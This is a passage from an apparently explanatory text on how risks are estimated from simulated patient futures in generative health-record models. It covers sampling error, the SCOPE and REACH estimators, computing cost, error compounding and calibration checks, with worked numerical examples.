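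Leaving out unfinished futures biases the estimate upwards, even when the cut-off is unrelated to the patient's condition. Suppose 20 of 100 futures would contain a stroke within a year, spread evenly over the months, but the token limit cuts off half of the futures at six months. Of the 50 complete futures, 10 contain a stroke. Of the 50 shortened ones, 5 contain a stroke and the other 45 do not. Comet's formula counts a shortened future only if it contains a stroke, so it leaves out those 45 and gives an estimate of 15/55, or 27%, when the right answer is 20%.

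The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to handle incomplete follow-up, avoids this bias by counting each future for as long as it lasts. In the first six months, 10 of 100 futures contain a stroke, so 90% remain stroke-free. In the second six months, 5 of the 45 futures still running contain a stroke, so 40/45 remain stroke-free. The probability of staying stroke-free for the full year is therefore 0.90 × 40/45 = 0.80, which gives a stroke risk of 20%. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explicitly account for such incomplete follow-up.

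Kaplan–Meier works only if the futures that stop early are otherwise like those that continue. That is doubtful here because a token limit cuts short futures with many events, and sicker patients have more events. Lyu and colleagues provide the best measurements, from running TWICE with two limits. At 4,096 tokens, 40.6% of the simulated futures stopped at the limit, and at 8,192 tokens, 28.5% did.

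The choice of limit hardly mattered for outcomes with horizons of two days or less, since 91% to 100% of futures were long enough to determine the outcome at either limit. Death in hospital can be determined only once the simulated patient dies or is discharged, which happened in 58% of futures with the shorter limit and 70% with the longer one. Futures with long, complicated stays are cut off before that point and drop out of the estimate. For 116 of the 8,947 stays, none of the 50 futures reached death or discharge under the shorter limit, so the researchers used the average death rate in the training data instead. The longer limit reduced that number to 3. It also raised the AUROC for death in hospital by 0.032, compared with an average gain of 0.006 for the 17 outcomes with short horizons.

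The token limit can also raise or lower the average estimate. A version of the model trained with a shorter context gave an average risk of death 1.08 times the training rate under the shorter limit and 1.00 times under the longer one. TWICE gave 1.12 times the training rate under both. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the token limit is part of the estimator and must be long enough to determine the outcome in nearly every simulated future. A risk estimated from simulated futures is therefore hard to judge without knowing what share of them finished.

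### How far chance can move the estimate

Even if every future finishes, *M*/*N* varies from one set of futures to the next. Let *p* be the model's own probability of the outcome, and score each future 1 if it contains the outcome and 0 if it does not. The average score is *p*, and its variance, the average squared distance from *p*, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The futures are independent, so the variance of their average is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is the square root of this:

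SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

For the heart failure patient, 12 readmissions in 100 futures give a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 6% to 18%. With 20 futures, the number used in the first ETHOS study, the standard error would be 7.3 points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many futures. The later ETHOS system generates at least 100, and Renc and colleagues show the resulting intervals as shaded bands around each patient's risk curve.

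In percentage points, the error shrinks as the outcome becomes rarer. As a share of the risk itself, it grows. The relative standard error is √((1 − *p*)/(*pN*)), which gives the last column of this table:

| Model's probability | Standard error with 100 futures | Chance that none of 100 futures contains the outcome | Futures needed for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 points | Almost zero | 400 |
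| 2% | 1.4 points | 13% | 4,900 |
| 1% | 1.0 points | 37% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 points | 90% | 99,900 |

The third column is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. With 100 futures, the smallest nonzero estimate is 1%, so a patient with a 0.1% risk will usually receive an estimate of zero and otherwise one at least ten times too high.

Estimates from too few simulated futures rank patients poorly for rare outcomes. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) compares a patient whose risk is 1 in 10,000 with another whose risk is ten times as high. With 100 futures each, the second patient receives the higher estimate only 9.4% of the time. In nearly all other cases, both estimates are zero. If ties count as half, as they do in the AUROC, the score for such pairs is 0.54, although the model's own probabilities would rank every pair correctly.

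Sampling error can also make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a true risk of 2%, and the event has exactly a 2% chance of appearing in each future the model simulates. With 50 futures per patient, about 364 patients get an estimate of 0%, 372 get 2%, and 264 get 4% or more. When patients are grouped by estimate, the 0% group has more events than predicted and the group at 4% or more has fewer.

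When researchers compare models across thousands of patients, some of this noise averages out, and adding more futures eventually helps little. Waxler and colleagues varied the number of futures for the largest Comet model and found that its scores began to flatten at roughly 64. Scores for new diseases, the rarest outcomes they tested, were the most sensitive to the number of futures. Their main tests of those diseases, each of which affected fewer than 1.5% of patients, used 60 futures. With 60 futures, a patient with a 1% risk has a 55% chance of an estimate of zero. In a version of TWICE, going from 20 to 40 futures raised the average AUROC by 0.022, while going from 40 to 50 added only 0.003. A flat curve shows that more futures would barely change the ranking of the whole group, but one patient's estimate from 50 futures still has the standard error given by the formula.

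### SCOPE and REACH

The model assigns a probability to the outcome token at every step, but a Monte Carlo estimate discards these probabilities and records only whether the token was drawn. Solo and colleagues propose two estimators that use the probabilities.

Suppose a future for the heart failure patient has just three steps before day 30. At these steps the model gives admission a probability of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, and the computer draws something else each time. The Monte Carlo method scores this future as 0. The first new estimator, SCOPE (Sum of Conditional Outcome Probability Estimates), adds the probabilities:

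0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.06

The second, REACH (Risk Estimation from Anticipated Conditional Hazards), calculates the chance of escaping admission at all three steps and subtracts it from 1:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97) = 0.0589

In both cases the final estimate is the average over all futures. The two methods also sample their futures differently.

#### How SCOPE works

SCOPE samples each future as usual and adds up the outcome's probability at every step. The sum runs through the step at which the outcome appears, or to the end of the future if the outcome never appears.

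SCOPE's estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the model's probability *p*. For example, if the model gives admission a probability of 0.02 at some step, the Monte Carlo method adds 1 for 2% of the futures that reach that step and 0 for the rest, which averages 0.02. SCOPE adds 0.02 for every future that reaches it. The two methods have the same average at each step, so their totals also have the same average.

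A single set of futures serves any number of outcomes, because the computer only has to save a few more probabilities at each step. The drawback is that a sum of probabilities can exceed 1. Solo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that the computer tosses until the first heads, up to three times, where heads is the outcome. Its true probability is 7/8, or 0.875. The four possible futures score as follows:

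| Future | Probability | Monte Carlo | SCOPE | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 1 | 1.0 | – |
| Tails, tails, heads | 1/8 | 1 | 1.5 | – |
| Three tails | 1/8 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.875 |

The SCOPE scores average 0.875, the correct value, but their variance is 0.172, compared with 0.109 for Monte Carlo. Capping the scores at 1 would keep them in the valid range but make the average too low. This problem mainly affects common outcomes, but it can also occur with rare ones. Solo and colleagues show this by adding a first step that usually ends the simulated future before any coin is tossed.

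#### How REACH works

REACH samples futures in which the outcome cannot happen. At each step *t*, the computer

1. records the outcome token's probability, *pₜ*;
2. sets that probability to zero and divides all the others by 1 − *pₜ*, so that they again add up to 1;
3. draws the next token from these adjusted probabilities.

When the future reaches its end, its score is

*R* = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*)

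In the coin example, the only future without heads is three tails, so REACH gives 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 every time.

The proof that REACH is unbiased follows from the second step. If a future without the outcome has probability *q* under ordinary sampling, REACH draws it with probability *q* / [(1 − *p₁*)…(1 − *pₙ*)], because it divides by 1 − *pₜ* at every step. Multiplying this by the product in the score gives back *q*. The average of the product over all REACH futures is therefore the sum of *q* over every future without the outcome. That sum is the model's probability that the outcome doesn't happen, so one minus the average is *p*.

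The same reasoning shows why REACH never has a higher variance than Monte Carlo. An ordinary future is equivalent to a two-stage draw: first an outcome-free future with score *R*, then a weighted coin that adds the outcome with probability *R*. The variance of the final 0 or 1 has one part from each stage:

*p*(1 − *p*) = Var(*R*) + E[*R*(1 − *R*)]

Here E means the average over futures. REACH stops after the first stage and reports *R* itself, so its variance is only Var(*R*). Statisticians call replacing a random draw with its average in this way Rao–Blackwellization. The second term cannot be negative, because *R* lies between 0 and 1. Solo and colleagues also prove that REACH's variance never exceeds SCOPE's.

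REACH can greatly reduce the number of futures needed. If half of a patient's outcome-free futures score 2% and the other half 10%, then *p* is 6%. The variance per future is 0.0564 for Monte Carlo and 0.0016 for *R*, so three REACH futures are about as precise as 100 ordinary ones.

Solo and colleagues call the second term, E[*R*(1 − *R*)], the outcome's spontaneity. It is high when the rest of the future leaves the outcome uncertain. When the preceding tokens almost determine whether the outcome occurs, each *R* is close to 0 or 1, and REACH gains little.

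REACH needs extra simulation for each outcome. For every ordinary future that contains the outcome, the computer has to return to the point just before the outcome and complete the future without it. For the heart failure patient, that means redoing 12 of 100 futures, while for an outcome with a 0.1% risk there is usually nothing to redo. The completed futures are used for calculation and may look odd. If the outcome is death, for instance, they follow a patient who cannot die.

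Both methods require the outcome to be a single token. This excludes diagnosis codes that Comet splits into several tokens, and test results in ETHOS and Comet, which use separate tokens for the test and its value. Solo and colleagues merged each test and its result into one token in their own model. For outcomes defined by several events, they suggest adding special outcome tokens to the timelines. Neither method corrects for unfinished futures. A SCOPE sum that stops at the token limit is too low because it omits the risk from the remaining time.

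### How much simulation the new estimators save

Solo and colleagues trained a model of about a billion parameters on MIMIC-IV, the public database of Boston hospital records that ETHOS also uses, and another on records from the University of Chicago. The models received the first 24 hours of each hospital stay and simulated the rest, up to 10,000 tokens. The researchers tested 11 outcomes in the Boston data and 10 of them in the Chicago data. For each method, they found the smallest number of generated tokens that kept the AUROC within 0.01 of the AUROC from 100 Monte Carlo futures.

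These are the Boston results for six outcomes, in tokens per patient:

| Outcome | Monte Carlo | SCOPE | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 30,000 | 30,000 | 31,000 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 33,000 | 36,000 | 26,000 |
| Fast heart rate | 24,000 | 27,000 | 21,000 |
| Death in hospital | 33,000 | 6,000 | 6,400 |
| Low blood sugar | 36,000 | 9,000 | 6,800 |
| Very low potassium | 51,000 | 600 | 610 |

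The median reduction in Boston was 2.5-fold for SCOPE and 2.7-fold for REACH. In Chicago, it was 3.2-fold and 3.4-fold, respectively. For the rarest outcomes in Boston, very low potassium and very high sodium, the reduction was more than 80-fold. A future in the Boston data averaged about 600 tokens, and a single SCOPE future ranked patients by their risk of very low potassium about as well as 85 ordinary ones.

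The largest reductions in token use are also the least certain. For very high sodium in Chicago, the 95% interval for SCOPE's reduction ran from 0.8-fold to 80-fold, so SCOPE may have needed more tokens than Monte Carlo. Monte Carlo with 100 futures is also a weak benchmark for rare outcomes. Its scores were still rising at that point, so a method could match them without coming close to the best ranking the model could give. Solo and colleagues compared the three estimators only with one another, so the results show how efficiently each extracts a risk from a model, but not whether another kind of model would predict better.

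For admission to intensive care, neither SCOPE nor REACH reduced the number of simulated futures needed in the Boston data. Solo and colleagues attribute this to low spontaneity: clinicians decide on the admission, usually after signs of trouble that are already in the timeline. They found the same contrast between outcomes when they reproduced the later ETHOS system. For death in hospital (1.85% of cases), 11 SCOPE futures or 10 REACH futures matched the AUROC of 100 ordinary ones. For admission to intensive care (15.4%), it took 89 SCOPE futures or 82 REACH futures.

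A hospital that monitors many outcomes would probably use SCOPE for most of them, because it requires no extra simulation, and keep REACH for the few that matter most. Across all 11 outcomes in the Boston data, REACH used slightly more tokens in total than the Monte Carlo method.

### The cost in computing time

Each token in a simulated future requires another run of the model, so simulating 100 futures of 600 tokens takes 60,000 runs for one patient, while a task-specific model needs one. Pang and colleagues limited their zero-shot tests to 5,000 patients per task because the simulations required so much computation.

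Solo and colleagues measured the computing time for the ETHOS system. In an hour on eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs), the original code produced 22,395 of the 4.3 million futures needed for one task. At that rate, the full task would take 1,537 GPU hours, or about two minutes on one GPU for each patient's 100 futures.

Much of this computation was avoidable, because the original code recalculated the whole timeline for every new token. Solo and colleagues added a cache that stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens, a standard technique in language models. The task then took about 165 GPU hours, or 14 seconds per patient. At that speed, a hospital updating one risk estimate for 1,000 inpatients every hour would need about 4 such GPUs instead of 36, before any reduction from SCOPE or REACH.

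Reproducing the system also revealed that the original code left dropout on during simulation. Dropout disables random parts of the network and is meant for training. With it on, each token comes from a slightly different network. The share of simulated futures with the outcome then estimates an average over those networks, which may differ from the probability the complete model would give.

Developers with limited computing power have to choose between a larger model and more simulation. In Lyu and colleagues' intensive care data, moving from 20 futures of at most 4,096 tokens to 40 or 50 futures of at most 8,192 raised the average AUROC by 0.029 to 0.034 for models of three sizes. Replacing the smallest model with one 6.8 times as large, while keeping the 20 shorter futures, raised it by 0.023. The smallest model with the most simulation scored 0.803, compared with 0.794 for the largest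 model with the least simulation. However, additional futures require more computation for every prediction, while the extra computation to train a larger model is needed only once.

Some models can also estimate risk without simulating futures. Delphi-2M can calculate some risks from its daily rates, and EveryQuery directly estimates the probability of a chosen outcome.

### Sampling error and model error

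Monte Carlo, SCOPE and REACH all converge on the same number, the probability that the model itself assigns to the outcome. "Unbiased" means only that they hit this number on average. The patient's real risk may be different, and the total error has two parts:

estimate − real risk = (estimate − model's probability) + (model's probability − real risk)

The error in the estimated probability has two parts, sampling error and model error. Simulating more futures reduces only the sampling error.

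Suppose the heart failure patient's real risk of readmission is 6% and the model's probability is 12%. With 100 futures, the standard error is 3.2 points and the typical total error is √(3.2² + 6²), or 6.8 points. With 10,000 futures, the standard error falls to 0.3 points but the total error only falls to 6.0, so a hundred times as much computing removes less than an eighth of the error. The 95% interval now runs from 11.4% to 12.6%, which is narrow but excludes the real risk. The shaded bands in the ETHOS system have the same limitation, because they show only how much the estimate would change if the computer sampled another 100 futures.

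*Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows both kinds of error in one model, which simulated 14 days for each of 670 patients. Going from 1 to 16 futures per patient cut the sampling error to a quarter, as the formula predicts, since √16 is 4. Yet even after recalibration, 44.2% of the simulated futures included a start of breathing support, compared with 29.7% of the real stays. For circulatory support, the figures were 42.7% and 27.3%. Differences of about 15 points are far too large to come from chance in a sample of this size. The mismatch between simulated and real stays also grew as the simulations became longer, because each simulated event becomes part of the history from which the model predicts the next one.

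Repeating a simulation with new random numbers shows only how much the estimate varies because of random sampling. If ten repetitions all give about 12%, the model's probability is about 12%, but that probability could still be wrong.

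## Checking simulated futures and stated risks against what happened

Model error becomes visible only when researchers compare a model's output with real records that it did not train on. They do this in three ways:

- In a validity check, they look for entries that could not occur in a real record, such as a diagnosis code that doesn't exist. A model that passes has learned the format of a record.
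- In a population check, they compare totals over many patients, such as the number who receive a diabetes code within a year. A model that passes could help a health system plan its clinics, but its forecasts for individual patients may still be poor.
- In a calibration check, they group patients by stated risk and count how often the outcome occurred in each group. Only this check shows whether a stated 12% means 12%, and only for the outcome, horizon and kind of patient tested.

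### Valid codes

Waxler and colleagues simulated 25 one-year futures for each of 20,000 patients and counted the events whose tokens did not fit together:

| Event | What made it invalid | Smallest Comet model | Largest Comet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The parts do not form a real code | 0.057% | 0.011% |
| Drug order | The parts do not form a real code | 0.037% | 0.0087% |
| Laboratory result | No value range follows the test | 0.0016% | 0.0002% |
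| Start of a visit | No department specialty follows | 0.012% | 0.006% |

In the largest model, about one simulated diagnosis in 9,000 was not a real code. This test checks only whether a code exists, so a prostate cancer code in a woman's simulated future would pass.

Some simulators use rules to prevent certain errors. The one in *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, built at the University of Tokyo Hospital, cannot discharge a patient who is not in hospital. The intensive care model of Li and colleagues cannot start breathing support for a patient who already has it. These rules make the simulated futures more coherent, but the absence of an error they prevent is not evidence of what the model has learned.

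### Totals over many patients

Waxler and colleagues used the same simulated futures to compare how often each diagnosis, drug, test and procedure occurred in the simulations and in those patients' real records. For each code, they took the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the real and simulated rates. Their score is the root mean square of these differences. If a code has a real rate of 2% and a simulated rate of 4%, the logarithms differ by log₁₀(2), or 0.30.

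The largest model scored 0.281 for diagnoses, 0.278 for laboratory tests, 0.264 for procedures and 0.215 for drugs. These logarithmic scores correspond to typical errors by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, which is looser than the strong agreement the researchers describe. Rare codes probably account for much of the error, because the score gives every code equal weight, and a diagnosis that only two of the 20,000 patients received could easily have appeared in one or four of them by chance.

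The researchers also measured how often two events occurred in the same patient within the year. This is a harder test, since a simulator could produce the right numbers of diabetes codes and metformin orders but assign them to different patients. The scores ranged from 0.047 for pairs of drugs to 0.210 for a laboratory test paired with a procedure. If the scores include pairs that never occurred together in either set of records, those pairs count as perfect agreement and make the scores look better.

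The Tokyo simulator went through a larger test. Its developers trained it on more than 200 million records from 2011 to 2022, then trained it further on entries from 2022 alone to match recent practice. They tested it on 7,907 other patients who stayed in the hospital in 2023. At noon on each day of a stay, up to day 30, they gave the model the patient's record so far, excluding laboratory results the hospital had not yet reported. This produced 103,579 prediction times, each with a real future of up to seven days. The model simulated 256 futures from each prediction time, and only two of the 26.5 million failed to finish, so the bias from unfinished futures is negligible here.

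| What the researchers compared | Agreement between real and simulated futures |
|---|---|
| Each code's share of all codes of its type (1,334 diagnoses, 293 drugs, 123 laboratory tests) | Correlation above 0.98 |
| How often two laboratory tests occur together | Correlation above 0.999 |
| Correlations between the results of different tests | Correlation above 0.98 |
| Distribution of results for each of 85 tests | Median distance 0.018 |
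| Number of entries in a seven-day future | Distance 0.024 |

The distances are Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A distance of 0.018 for potassium would mean that the shares of real and simulated results below any given level differ by at most 1.8 percentage points.

The correlations in the first row would still be a perfect 1 if a simulator produced every diagnosis twice as often as it should, because each code's share of the total would not change. The comparison of timeline lengths checks for this error. The test patients were the hospital's newest, with records spanning a median of only 128 days, so the results may differ for patients with decades of history.

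One test checked whether the simulated timelines varied in length as much as they should. For each prediction time, the researchers took the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 256 simulated lengths, which should contain the real length 90% of the time. They repeated the test for ranges meant to contain anything from 0% to 100% of the real lengths. At the seven-day horizon, the actual percentages differed from the intended ones by an average of 1.8 percentage points. The average difference was larger at the other horizons, up to 6.2 points.

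### Right totals, weak forecasts

A simulator can match a population perfectly without predicting individual patients' futures. Suppose we take the real futures of 10,000 patients and randomly reassign one to each patient. Every code is valid and every total is correct, but a healthy 30-year-old may receive the future of an 85-year-old with heart failure.

The Tokyo researchers used a similar baseline, drawing random timelines from the hospital's 2022 records without regard to the patient's history. The median distance for laboratory results was 0.040, compared with 0.018 for the simulator. The simulator's smaller distance suggests that it uses each patient's history, but the random timelines were still off by only about four percentage points on a typical test.

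Shmatko and colleagues gave Delphi-2M the histories, up to age 60, of about 63,600 UK Biobank participants who were not in its training data, and simulated one future for each. Disease rates at ages 70 to 75 in the simulated futures closely matched the real rates, as did the differences in disease rates between people with high and low levels of smoking, drinking and body mass.

The individual forecasts were much less accurate. In the first year after age 60, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, and 20 years later fewer than 14% were. Predictions from age and sex alone were correct 12% to 13% of the time. Adding a person's disease history therefore improved accuracy by four or five percentage points at first, and by less than two after 20 years.

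A low hit rate doesn't prove that the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose a man's next diagnosis has a 50% chance of being high blood pressure, a 30% chance of being arthritis and a 20% chance of being cataract. A perfect simulator draws from these same probabilities, so its draw matches reality with probability

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

With hundreds of possible diagnoses, even a perfect simulator would usually be wrong. The hit rate is therefore less informative than its improvement over predictions based on age and sex alone, and for Delphi-2M that improvement is small.

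Simulated lives that match the population as a whole are still useful for some purposes. Shmatko and colleagues trained a second model only on lives that Delphi-2M had simulated from birth, then tested it on real people. Its average AUROC was 0.74, three percentage points below the original's. The simulated lives therefore preserved most of the relationships between diseases that the original model had learned, so researchers could use them where privacy rules restrict access to real records.

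### How errors compound

During training, a model predicts each token from a real history, but during simulation an early error becomes part of the history and can cause later ones.

Suppose that patients with a chronic lung disease have, on average, 0.5 hospital admissions a year from new causes, plus 0.5 for every admission in the previous year. The group then has a steady average of one admission per patient per year, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. A model has learned the pattern slightly wrong and adds 0.6 for every earlier admission instead of 0.5:

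| Simulated year | Calculation | Admissions per patient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 | 1.10 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.10 | 1.16 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.16 | 1.20 | 20% |
| Long run | 0.5 / (1 − 0.6) | 1.25 | 25% |

Only the first year's prediction starts from a real history, so a researcher who tested the model only on real histories would find the 10% error but miss the rest.

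Simulated histories can also drift into combinations of events that few real patients have, where the model had little data to learn from. Other errors correct themselves. For example, if a simulated future skips a weekly blood test, a good model makes the test more likely at the next step.

### Drift in an intensive care model

In a November 2026 paper, Li and colleagues measured this drift directly in their model of intensive care patients. The user picks a future time, and the model, a transformer, returns probabilities for 64 measurements, such as heart rate, and rates for 25 types of event, rather than predicting the next token. To simulate a stay, the computer draws from these, adds the results to the history and queries the model again, so errors can compound as they do in a generative record model.

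The researchers simulated 16 futures for each of 670 patients, starting at admission to intensive care. They cut off the real and simulated stays after a fixed number of events, from 1 to 256, and compared the mix of event types. Total variation distance, their measure of the difference, is the share of simulated events that would have to change type to reproduce the real mix. This distance rose by 0.038 with each doubling of the number of events (95% interval 0.033 to 0.042). The fitted line implies a rise of about 0.30 over the eight doublings from 1 event to 256. A second measure, based on which events follow which, also rose with every doubling.

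These figures come from the recalibrated version of the model, in which the researchers had already corrected the probabilities and event rates using a separate set of patients. This is also the version that simulated too many starts of breathing and circulatory support. Other results over the 14 days were mixed:

| Measure | Real stays | Simulated stays |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in intensive care | 2.80 days | 2.92 days |
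| Left intensive care alive | 89.9% | 92.1% |
| Died in intensive care | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Patient-hours with both kinds of support | 1.16% | 0.63% |
| Average length of breathing support, when the record shows a stop | 38.7 hours | 20.6 hours |
| Periods of breathing support with no recorded stop | 10.6% | 40.0% |

The simulated average stay is accurate to within 5%, but the simulation misses almost a third of the deaths. Planners could use these futures to estimate how many beds will be full, but the futures would need further correction before a doctor could use them to estimate a patient's risk of dying.

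Matching bed use required very little information. Li and colleagues also fitted a Markov model, which uses only a patient's current support and the number of hours since admission. Its average error was 1.53%, compared with 1.58% for the neural network, for the hourly shares of patients who were on no support, on one kind, on both kinds, discharged or dead. A variant that also uses the time spent on the current support had an error of 1.24%.

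The neural network's advantage over the Markov models appeared when patients' history mattered. The researchers formed 404 pairs of patients who were on the same single kind of support at the same hour after admission. One patient in each pair had just moved up from no support, and the other had just come down from both kinds. The patients who had moved up were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be free of support at some point in the next 24 hours (95% interval 0.3 to 12.9). The neural network predicted a difference of 6.4 points, while the Markov models predicted none because they treat the two patients as identical. The neural network got the direction right, but the interval is wide, so the close match in size is partly luck.

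For some planning questions, the errors in event counts hardly matter. Li and colleagues used the simulated stays to compare two ways of ordering staff tasks, either first come, first served or urgent tasks first. With few staff, putting urgent tasks first cut the total wait for those tasks by 15.8 hours per patient with simulated stays and 15.0 hours with real stays run through the same virtual unit. At two higher staffing levels, the reductions were 8.4 and 1.7 hours with simulated stays, and 7.9 and 1.9 hours with real ones. Simulated patients can therefore stand in for real ones in this comparison, but the results don't show how long anyone would wait in a real hospital, because the staffing levels and task times were assumptions.

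### How to read a calibration check

Here is an invented calibration check of 10,000 patients, sorted by stated risk into ten groups of 1,000:

| Group | Average stated risk | Expected cases | Actual cases | Observed frequency | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 | 18 | 1.8% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2% | 20 | 29 | 2.9% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3% | 30 | 38 | 3.8% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 50 | 54 | 5.4% | 0.4 |
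| 5 | 7% | 70 | 68 | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| 6 | 10% | 100 | 88 | 8.8% | 1.2 |
| 7 | 15% | 150 | 118 | 11.8% | 3.2 |
| 8 | 20% | 200 | 146 | 14.6% | 5.4 |
| 9 | 30% | 300 | 199 | 19.9% | 10.1 |
| 10 | 50% | 500 | 310 | 31.0% | 19.0 |
| All | 14.3% | 1,430 | 1,068 | 10.7% | |

A calibration curve plots the observed frequency against the stated risk. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the curve starts slightly above the diagonal and ends far below it, because the model understates low risks and overstates high ones.

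The observed-to-expected ratio, one of three common kinds of summary, divides actual cases by expected cases. Here it is 1,068/1,430, or 0.75. The ratio measures only the overall level. If the model had predicted 200 too few cases in the low-risk groups and 200 too many in the high-risk groups, the ratio would be 1.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated risk and observed frequency, weighted by the size of each group. In this example it is 4.2 points, or 0.042, but the gap is 19 points for the patients with the highest risks, for whom a doctor is most likely to act. The measure is also low for almost any model of a rare outcome. If 0.4% of patients have the outcome and a model gives everyone a risk of zero, the expected calibration error is only 0.004.

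The slope and intercept come from fitting a line to the logarithms of the odds, where the odds of a risk *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*):

ln(observed odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(stated odds)

Perfect calibration gives an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. In the example, *a* is about −0.8 and *b* about 0.7. A slope below 1 means the stated risks are too spread out, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. Slopes below 1 are common when a model has fitted chance patterns in its training data. Some analysts fix the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept, so that the intercept measures only whether risks are too high or too low overall.

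All these measures need enough patients to be reliable. With 100 patients per group instead of 1,000, chance alone would typically move the observed frequency in a group with a 10% risk by 3 points. Even a calibrated model can be useless if it gives every patient the same risk. A model that gave all 10,000 patients a risk of 10.7% would be perfectly calibrated overall but would not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

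### Published calibration results

*High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* provides the strongest results for risks taken from simulated futures. The researchers tested eight events: discharge, death in hospital, red cell transfusion, platelet transfusion, orders for drugs against MRSA (a resistant bacterium), low sodium, low potassium, and low neutrophils (a type of white blood cell). The observed-to-expected ratios were close to 1 for all eight over horizons of one to seven days, without recalibration. The calibration curves also stayed close to the diagonal, though the model slightly overestimated the risk of abnormal laboratory results.

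The 103,579 prediction times come from only 7,907 patients, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. A patient who stayed for 30 days contributed about 30 prediction times, so long stays dominate the results. At most 102 hospital stays ended in death, and with so few deaths, chance alone typically moves the observed-to-expected ratio by about 10%. The results also come from one hospital and extend only a week ahead.

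Waxler and colleagues checked a longer horizon. For each of the 20,000 patients in their fidelity tests, they calculated the share of simulated futures with a given number of visits in the next year. The expected calibration errors for the largest Comet model were:

| Type of visit | None | Few | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 0.043 | 0.051 (1–2) | 0.050 (3–5) | 0.041 (6 or more) |
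| Emergency | 0.030 | 0.029 (1) | 0.022 (2) | 0.018 (3 or more) |
| Hospital admission | 0.017 | 0.024 (1) | 0.009 (2) | 0.004 (3 or more) |

Larger models generally had lower errors. For example, the error for having no office visits fell from 0.065 in the smallest model to 0.043 in the largest. Errors were lowest for repeated hospital admissions, partly because few patients have them. With 25 futures per patient, sampling error also contributes to these figures, so the model's own probabilities may be better calibrated than the table suggests.

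A more serious problem is that Waxler and colleagues included only people who had another visit more than a year after the prediction time. This rule excludes anyone who died or moved to another health system during that year, and it could not have been applied at the prediction time because it depends on later visits. As a result, a model's probabilities could look correct in this group but be wrong for all patients taken together, or vice versa.

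Shmatko and colleagues checked the daily disease rates that Delphi-2M computes without simulation. Within each sex and five-year age band, they grouped people by their predicted rate of a disease and found that the predicted and observed rates matched closely. Each prediction came from an entry less than a year before the date being predicted, so the check supports the model's short-term risk estimates when a person's history is up to date.

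It does not test risks estimated from simulated futures 15 years ahead. The simulations from age 60 could not test such risks for individuals either, because a single simulated future per person gives a risk of either 0% or 100%. The closest evidence is for groups: when Shmatko and colleagues divided the participants by earlier diseases and by estimated risk, the simulated differences in later disease rates resembled the real ones.

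### Test sets with extra cases

When an outcome is rare, researchers often add cases to the test set to have enough to measure how well a model ranks patients by risk. Waxler and colleagues did this for first-time diagnoses within two years. A first heart attack occurred in 1.0% of their test population but 9.4% of the test set. For alcohol use disorder, the share rose from 0.3% to 9.3%.

The extra cases don't affect AUROC, but they severely distort calibration. Adding cases at random multiplies the odds of the outcome by the same factor in every risk group. For heart attack, the factor is (0.094/0.906) / (0.010/0.990), or about 10. A model with perfectly correct risks would produce these results:

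| Correct stated risk | Observed frequency in the test set |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 20% | 72% |

An analyst who plotted this curve would wrongly conclude that the model greatly understates risk, and a model that overstated every patient's odds tenfold would look perfectly calibrated.

The analyst can undo the enrichment by giving each added case less weight. Waxler and colleagues used such weights for AUROC and PR-AUC, but they do not report calibration for these tasks. Their results therefore show how well Comet ranks patients by their risk of a first heart attack, but not whether about 3% of patients with a stated risk of 3% go on to have one. There is reason to doubt the stated risks for chronic diseases, because a simulated patient needed fewer diagnosis codes than a real one to count as a case.

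### Recalibration on local data

If a model's risks are consistently too high or too low, a hospital can correct them without retraining the model. It collects the stated risks and real outcomes of some of its own patients, fits the intercept and slope, and applies the resulting formula to new patients. It should then test the corrected risks on patients it did not use for the fit. With the values from the invented table, a stated risk of 50% becomes 31%, one of 1% becomes 1.8%, and the heart failure patient's 12% becomes 10%.

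Li and colleagues show how much recalibration can help when the model predicts from a real history. They recalibrated predictions for 24 combinations of outcome and horizon on one set of patients and tested them on another. The median calibration slope was 0.988, and 17 of the 24 slopes were between 0.9 and 1.1. For measurements predicted 72 hours ahead, ranges meant to contain 80% of the real values contained 65.5% before recalibration and 81.4% after.

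The model was well calibrated on real histories, but its simulated stays still had too few deaths and too many starts of organ support. A hospital that uses simulated futures to estimate risks therefore has to check and correct those estimates, because checking the model's one-step predictions is not enough.

Recalibration has several other limits:

- It doesn't improve ranking, because it keeps all patients in the same order.
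- It requires real outcomes for each task. A recalibrated estimate is no longer fully zero-shot, and a hospital that wants 50 outcomes at three horizons has 150 formulas to fit.
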